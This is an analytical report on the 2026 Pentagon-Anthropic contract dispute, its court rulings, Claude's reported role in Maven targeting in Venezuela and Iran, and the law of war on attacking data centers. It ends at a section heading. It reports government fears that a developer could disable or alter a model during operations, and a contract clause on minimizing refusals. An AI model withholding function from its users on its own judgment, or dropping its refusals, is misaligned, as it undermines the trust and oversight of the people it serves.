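In a strategy memorandum issued on January 9, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Once a contract contains this clause, the developer's usage policy no longer restricts the Pentagon, but American law and any refusals the developer has trained into the model still do.

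Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. In 2024 Hickey judged that civilian progress in AI added little to military strength, partly because armed forces would have to test models extensively first. The 30-day target would remove most of that delay. If the Pentagon meets it, a foreign analyst can try the models on sale today to learn roughly what American officers will be using next month. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not fully behave as people intend.

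The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. In the fall of 2025, it and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. During those talks, the Pentagon told the company it would have to drop every usage restriction, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

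### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already much looser than its public policy. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. When Anthropic announced its exceptions for government agencies in 2024, it ruled out malicious cyber operations, so the private terms seem to have loosened more than outsiders could tell.

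In the talks, Anthropic agreed to give up most of what remained, but it would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, 2026. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit the mass surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

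Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the weapons, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei's objection to the weapons could lapse as the technology improves, but the objection to surveillance would not.

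Anthropic had no way to enforce either limit. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. This settles much of the earlier uncertainty about what Anthropic could see of Claude's classified use through Palantir.

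The Pentagon could therefore have agreed to the limits and then broken them without Anthropic finding out. If it had planned to do that, it would probably have signed and avoided the dispute. Its refusal suggests that it expected the contract terms to bind it, or that it objected in principle to a supplier setting them.

### The Pentagon's argument about control

Hegseth argued that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations, which belong to the president and the officials who answer to him. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief negotiator with Anthropic, likewise wrote in a memorandum that terms stricter than the law gave the company an "operational veto."

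Michael offered two pieces of evidence. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a call that could be badly timed in a missile attack. He also cited a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

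Supporters of the Pentagon distinguished between refusing its business and accepting it with conditions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its contracts. Thayer objected when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have.

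Planners need to know in advance what their tools will do, and few people would want a software company to approve individual missions. These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a weaker reason to stop others from buying it, as Hegseth soon tried to do. Still, the Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years. In that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

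### From ultimatum to replacement

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other federal agency.

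Hegseth also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon might use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused two days later and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Those two descriptions can both be true, because a supplier the military depends on can be dangerous if it might withdraw at a bad moment. But the remedies conflict, since a designation takes Claude out of military systems and the Defense Production Act would have kept it there.

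At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial dealings. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon.

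The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here." The designation letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

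Employees of competing companies sided with Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how to prevent catastrophic misuse. In Washington, a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities on March 13, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In 2018, Google's staff had written to their own chief executive, and the company let its Maven contract expire. In the 2026 briefs, employees instead asked judges to protect a competitor. The briefs did not stop OpenAI's deal, and Google agreed to new terms with the Pentagon in April.

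### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said it also had limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and claimed its deal was safer than Anthropic's. Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every contract, so those limits had to fit within that clause. A company could comply by restating what the law already forbids or by building safeguards into the technology. Amodei apparently thought OpenAI had chosen technical safeguards. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, he wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to was "safety theater."

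The released contract cannot settle who was right, because the February amendment's "System Oversight" section, where a reader would expect to learn how the limits are checked, is redacted. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained show that OpenAI's engineers may deploy to "warfighting support settings." Engineers there could learn more about how the military uses a model than Anthropic could after handing one over, which might help OpenAI notice a breach. But a commercial developer's employees would then be directly supporting combat units, and a rival would have trouble describing that work as civilian.

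The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" concerns an earlier step, on February 6, when OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document accepting P00003, an expanded version of the 2025 contract. The released copy of P00003 contains the phrase, but OpenAI maintains that this copy is a Pentagon draft whose wording it rejected. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested to Biddle that the government had mixed up its documents when it answered the records request.

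Some evidence counts against that explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received is marked as a draft. The government lawyer who first called the document the signed version took that back only after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. An administrative mistake is still possible, and the unredacted final text would resolve the matter.

OpenAI says, though, that the Pentagon proposed the language. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the refusals trained into a model are among the last limits a developer has on how the customer uses it. A developer that also agreed to minimize refusals would leave almost every decision about use to the customer.

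### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and Lin found no sensible basis for thinking it would turn to sabotage.

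The Northern District of California also said the government's case kept changing. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he had dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. The law requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures first, but Lin found only boilerplate about them. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract.

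Lin also found unlawful retaliation for speech. Michael's memorandum had linked the rising risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic had argued in this lawsuit that the legal principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. The ruling struck down the designation under § 3252 and Hegseth's ban on outside business, and it stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but it does not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

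Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military suppliers during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box," while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

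On September 25, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that the statute requires no bad motive, and that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes the military even more dependent on such updates.

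Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deceptive, subversive acts because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage." She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
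| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to give Anthropic a hearing first | A hearing afterward was enough because of the urgency |
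| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The difference between the laws explains how one designation could fail in court while the other survived. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the courts also disagreed about free speech and notice, where they applied the same Constitution to largely the same events. That disagreement came from their different views of why Anthropic was excluded. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms for two years and threatened the company only after the press reported the dispute. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a term the Pentagon had made essential.

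The majority's point about new versions is stronger than the government's original claim about a remote shutdown. But it applies to every developer of a closed model, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Signing an "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the danger either, since government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If the Pentagon was instead worried that Anthropic would openly refuse, it could have bought another model.

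The government's best reply is that ending the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude, because contractors' products also used it. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer to cut off Claude entirely rather than slowly investigate every contractor's use of it. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors.

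Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The petition was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because that court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

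### What a rival learns from the refusal

A foreign government can believe that Anthropic meant what it said, because the company's refusal put substantial revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By comparison, Google's 2018 pledge on weapons cost it little future business that it wanted at the time.

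Anthropic's statement offers a foreign government very little, however. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and Amodei expressly supported lawful intelligence work against other countries. The limit on autonomous weapons would last only until models became reliable enough. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, so a rival who had thought of Anthropic as the cautious company would have learned from its refusal how much military work it was doing.

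The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more to a rival than the designation does, because Hegseth's warning implied that the government might take a model its developer did not want to supply on those terms. Until February 2026, an analyst could assume that a company's models were unavailable for defense work if the company had decided to stay out of it, though the company could reverse that decision. After the warning, an analyst planning for the worst would count every advanced American model as available to the armed forces, whatever its developer's policy.

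The outcome also supports a milder reading, that an American developer can evidently still say no to the Pentagon and survive. Hegseth did not carry out that threat, and Anthropic sued the government, won in one court and kept its commercial business. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Anthropic as preparing for a highly anticipated stock market debut. But Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of frontier AI, because OpenAI announced its own agreement the next day.

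The Pentagon signed a replacement in about a day but took months to remove Claude. It allowed up to 180 days for the removal and has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. The delay is a rough public measure of how deeply Claude was integrated, since a military can much more quickly drop a tool that few people use. Outsiders could not have inferred the extent of integration from the $2 million that the Pentagon had obligated under Anthropic's 2025 agreement.

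The lawsuits gave rivals other details that inspectors would have struggled to get. Lin's ruling describes how cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, what the monitor on Claude Gov records, and who can read the results. These details are public because Anthropic refused and went to court. The corresponding part of the contract that OpenAI agreed to is blacked out.

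The designation may even have made Anthropic easier to classify. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said in the California case that the § 3252 label would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could then use Claude for commercial work and another model for military work. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many do, a rival could treat Claude as a civilian model with more confidence than at any time since 2024.

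That confidence might be misplaced. In April, while the Washington designation was in force, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, according to news reports cited by the Northern District of California. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon.

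## Commercial AI in war and Iran's attacks on data centers, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. American forces used the Maven Smart System, whose language model was Claude, to help choose targets. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. By the end of March, Iran had threatened 18 companies by name.

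### Claude in Venezuela

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The raid involved bombing across Caracas and killed 83 people, according to Venezuela's defense ministry. In February The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation through Palantir. The Pentagon declined to comment. According to To Vima, which carried the Journal's article, Anthropic said any use of Claude had to comply with its policies and that it worked closely with partners to ensure this.

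Claude's role in the capture of Maduro is still unknown. A Guardian report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the model's abilities range from processing PDFs to piloting drones. Translating a document and ranking targets would both count as using it in the operation. Anthropic may not have known how Claude was used either. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* reports that an Anthropic employee later asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model. That would fit the later court finding that the company cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude.

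### Maven and the target counts in Iran

The Washington Post reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The White House said on April 8 that the military had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defense targets, as Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's count, probably because planners had prepared many of the initial targets before the war. Both totals cover the whole force and are weak evidence of what any model contributed.

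CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Maven gathers intelligence on one map. The version used by Central Command, the headquarters running the war, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. An officer selects the target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Officers previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

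Claude works through Palantir's AI Platform, which lets officers query the system in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS takes both statements from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The official's figures come without a published measurement to support them.

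Accounts of Claude's role in Iran differ. According to Hvylya, citing the Post, Maven and Claude together suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on. Drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets.

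The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Post describes Claude and older software working together. If an officer asks for every missile battery in a province, ranked by importance, Claude might interpret the request and write up the ranking while the older software supplies the coordinates. Defense One's claim that most of the speed came from the older software is well supported. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude did not reach classified networks until November 2024. But a tool that ranks targets can influence which ones an officer chooses, even if other software found them.

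Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on March 11 that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds, but did not name them. The reports of Claude's use against Iran relied on two unnamed sources, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026). The reports are still credible because Amodei had written two days before the war that the Pentagon used Claude extensively for operational planning.

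Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) asks whether they had time to do it properly. Reviewing even 500 recommendations in a day, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people on eight-hour shifts. Buzatu notes that no public report describes a review on that scale. At the same pace, reviewing all 1,000 targets would require at most 63 people, not counting lawyers and commanders. That is a small number for a military headquarters, and Central Command could have found them, so a cursory review would reflect its priorities more than any limit imposed by the software.

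### The school in Minab

Around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission later attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Amnesty International counted 156, while early reports gave at least 175. Amnesty also found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The missiles therefore seem to have hit where planners aimed them, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

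The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another that day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd were war crimes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The investigators concluded that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

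A preliminary Pentagon inquiry also found the United States at fault, The New York Times reported in March. The school building had once belonged to the neighboring base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, The Nightly's reprint of the Times report, said people briefed on the inquiry did not yet know why planners had used outdated information or who had failed to check it. In July, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

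AI's role is much less certain. Central Command declined to discuss it in March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Defense One argued that Maven had let targeting run faster than people could check it, but this was an inference from the failure itself.

Three sources later told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, and did so for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In October, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff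 trusted those recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg investigation and adds that the Pentagon had not published its own findings by October 23.

These accounts are consistent, though both rely on unnamed people. An outdated record entered the system with a warning attached, the software put the site on a list, and officers approved it. Nobody in these reports attributes the recommendation to Claude. Maven could have listed a site with that label without a language model, and the same label would have misled an officer working from a paper file. It is plausible but unproven that the speed of the process and trust in its output discouraged the check that would have saved the school.

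The case also shows that Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, which concerned whether models are reliable enough, doesn't cover errors in the data, because even a perfectly reliable model can recommend a school as a target if the record it works from is wrong.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts all three as targets and calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, leaves open whether the Bahrain data center was a target, because the drone may have narrowly missed it or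 been aimed at something else.

Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Customers in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food delivery services, and the data centers were still not working normally on March 11. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, says American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

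*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, since its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iranian state television said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attack, wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting that role. The difference may come from translation, but it matters legally because "highlight" implies that the attacker already believed the centers had a military role, while "identify" implies that it did not yet know.

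### Iran's lists

On March 11 the semi-official Tasnim News Agency published a list of dozens of facilities in the region under the heading "Enemy Technology Infrastructure." The list included offices and data centers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, which the IRGC considered legitimate targets.

The second list, of March 31, named companies instead of sites. The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets." From 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, it said, it would attack one company's facility for every assassination in Iran. It told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) gives all 18 names, which fall roughly into these groups:

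- **Software, cloud and consumer technology:** Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, Meta, Apple and Palantir
- **Chips, computers and networks:** Nvidia, Intel, Cisco, Dell and HP
- **Other American industry and finance:** Boeing, GE, Tesla and JP Morgan
- **Others:** G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Spire Solution

Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

### When a data center becomes a military objective

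Under the law of war, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and only military objectives are open to attack. The accepted definition comes from Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same rule binds them as customary law. It has two parts, and an object must meet both:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
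2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For data centers, the important words are "use," meaning what the building does now, and "purpose," meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first part of the test, a contribution to military action, fairly easy to meet. A center that processes intelligence or runs a targeting model meets it, while one that only stores personnel files on US Army Corps of Engineers park rangers does not. The second part, an advantage from the attack, depends more on circumstances. The advantage must be concrete, not just a hope that the attack might somehow hurt the enemy.

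Amazon's share in the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability does not make every Amazon building a lawful target, because the contract is with the company, while the legal test applies to a particular building at a particular time. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a center supporting that contract is targetable, referring to a building that does the contract's work. Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon alone, and data centers there would qualify as targets much more easily than one serving shoppers in Dubai.

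Amazon's $11 billion site in Indiana held 500,000 chips that helped build Claude, The Intercept reports. By Klonowska and Schmitt's reading, training a model before the military deploys it does not make such a site a target. Kalpouzos adds that the answer could change if the site were currently fine-tuning the model for military operations. This exception could become important because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements provide for repeated refinement of the companies' models and Hegseth wants new versions within 30 days. A developer that keeps adjusting a model for the armed forces may give its training centers a continuing military use.

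Under the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's manual shares, an attacker that is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, as Buzatu points out. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the value of the target, the chance of being wrong and the harm a mistake would cause. But an attacker may not bomb a building to find out what is inside. If the usual translation is right, Iranian state television's explanation amounts to saying that Iran did this.

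### Applying the test in the Gulf

No public evidence shows that any military used the three damaged data centers, but there are reasons to suspect it. Amazon hosts Maven, according to RUSI, and Claude reached Palantir's classified customers on Amazon's infrastructure. Armed forces also prefer to keep computing near the fighting, because the delay in sending data over long distances can ruin a time-sensitive operation. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think that any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing files.

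However, American rules require cloud contractors to keep the Pentagon's data inside the United States, unless the data is on the department's premises or an authorized official allows an exception. The Gulf data centers were not on American bases, and Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the United States would have put classified data in them. But Iran began armed conflicts with the Emirates and Bahrain by bombing them, so work for their armed forces could also have made a center targetable.

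RUSI finds it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States ran military work at these sites. If so, Iran should have treated them as civilian, and the attack on the two Emirati centers was unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt do not reach a final verdict because Iran might have had information that it did not publish. Their reservation is fair, but Iran had good reason to release such evidence after the strike and made only a general accusation.

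### A building with both kinds of customer

If one of the centers did run a targeting model for American forces, on servers next to those of a bank and a hospital, most lawyers would regard the entire building as a military objective. They disagree about what obligations the attacker would have toward the bank and the hospital. Under the rule of proportionality, even a lawful target may not be attacked if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

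The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers, at least when the military ones could not be hit separately. The attacker must still count injuries to staff and damage to neighboring buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that damage to the civilian parts counts too. The attacker would also have to consider less harmful methods, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

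| Expected effect of bombing the shared center | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of servers that run the targeting model | Military advantage | Military advantage |
| Loss of the bank's and hospital's servers in the same building | Not counted | Counted as civilian harm |
| Injuries to staff or people nearby | Counted | Counted |
| Foreseeable deaths because the hospital lost its systems | Counted | Counted |
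| Customers unable to check their bank balances | Not counted as mere inconvenience | Not counted as mere inconvenience |

The American legal position gives less protection even to American companies' data centers. If Iran could show that a shared Amazon data center was running military work, it could cite that position to justify ignoring the other customers' servers.

Moffet and Travers reject much of this, arguing that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even when the military use is real, because explosives cannot pick out particular servers. Their argument would protect almost any shared center, including one that an army depended on heavily, and Buzatu thinks it unsatisfactory to ignore real military value whenever civilians use the same facility. A narrower and better objection is that cloud companies keep copies in several places and can move work between them, so destroying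 one center may barely slow an army down. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strike would usually still offer enough military advantage to meet the definition of a military objective, but very little to weigh against civilian losses in the proportionality test.

### Failure to tell, or a choice to punish

Iran's actions could be evidence that an enemy can no longer distinguish commercial from military AI. RUSI's analysts say that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a large commercial cloud, or how much. Companies don't publish customer lists, and a computing job that runs in Dubai in the morning may run elsewhere by evening. Iran therefore probably could not tell whether a particular data center was doing military work.

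But ignorance does not explain Iran's choice of companies. An attacker who wanted to weaken American military AI but didn't know where it ran would start with the firms most likely to be involved. Palantir, Microsoft, Google and Oracle fit that description, but JP Morgan and Tesla have little visible role in military AI, and Apple is hardly a better candidate. Anthropic's absence is even harder to explain this way, because newspapers had been reporting for weeks that Claude was part of Maven. Iran may have left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they had few buildings within its reach, but that cannot be why it omitted Amazon, whose data centers it had already hit.

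The terms of the threat also suggest punishment. A building's legal status depends on what goes on inside it, and an assassination in Tehran doesn't change that. By threatening to attack one facility for each killing, the IRGC was trying to use the companies as leverage over American and Israeli decisions. The evacuation warnings are ambiguous because the law encourages them, but they also serve the purpose of a threat by frightening employees.

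RUSI offers three motives for the March 1 strikes, which may have worked together. Iran could hurt Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe places to invest, along with American technology companies that drive the US stock market. It could perhaps disrupt or learn about military computing. It could also make ordinary people feel the effects of the war when their payments stopped working. Only the second motive depends on military use of the data centers. RUSI also notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a smaller presence in the region, and an attack on any foreign company's data center would have scared investors. Nationality predicts which companies Iran named better than work on military AI does, since nearly all were American and the prominent exception, G42, belongs to a state that Iran was bombing.

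So the lists are weak evidence that the AI developers' policy changes made their industry a target. Amazon's share in the Pentagon's cloud contract dates from 2022, before any of those changes, and Iran might have attacked prominent American companies regardless of their usage policies. The military work did make it easier to believe the accusation that cloud companies are part of the American war effort. An IRGC spokesman can cite published contracts and reports about Maven to support it, even if they contain no information about the building in question.

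Buzatu wants armed forces to separate their computing from civilian data centers as far as they can, and Moffet and Travers argue that the law already requires this. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take precautions requires strict physical separation. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents in a dedicated center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centers that can run separately from its commercial ones. Separation would limit the damage from an attack on a real military target and remove an excuse for attacking civilian data centers. It would help less against an enemy that chooses targets by their owners' nationality, or one that cannot tell which data centers are military. Amazon keeps the locations of its Pentagon-only data centers secret for good reason, but outsiders therefore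 cannot confirm that its other buildings are civilian.

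## Commercial models across Pentagon networks, December 2025 to December 2026

Iran had to guess which data centers did military work, but the Pentagon publicly identified American companies that did. On May 1, 2026, it named eight that had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. By then, more than a million of its staff had used a commercial model on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. By the fall, a Pentagon agency was also influencing what some developers researched.

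### GenAI.mil

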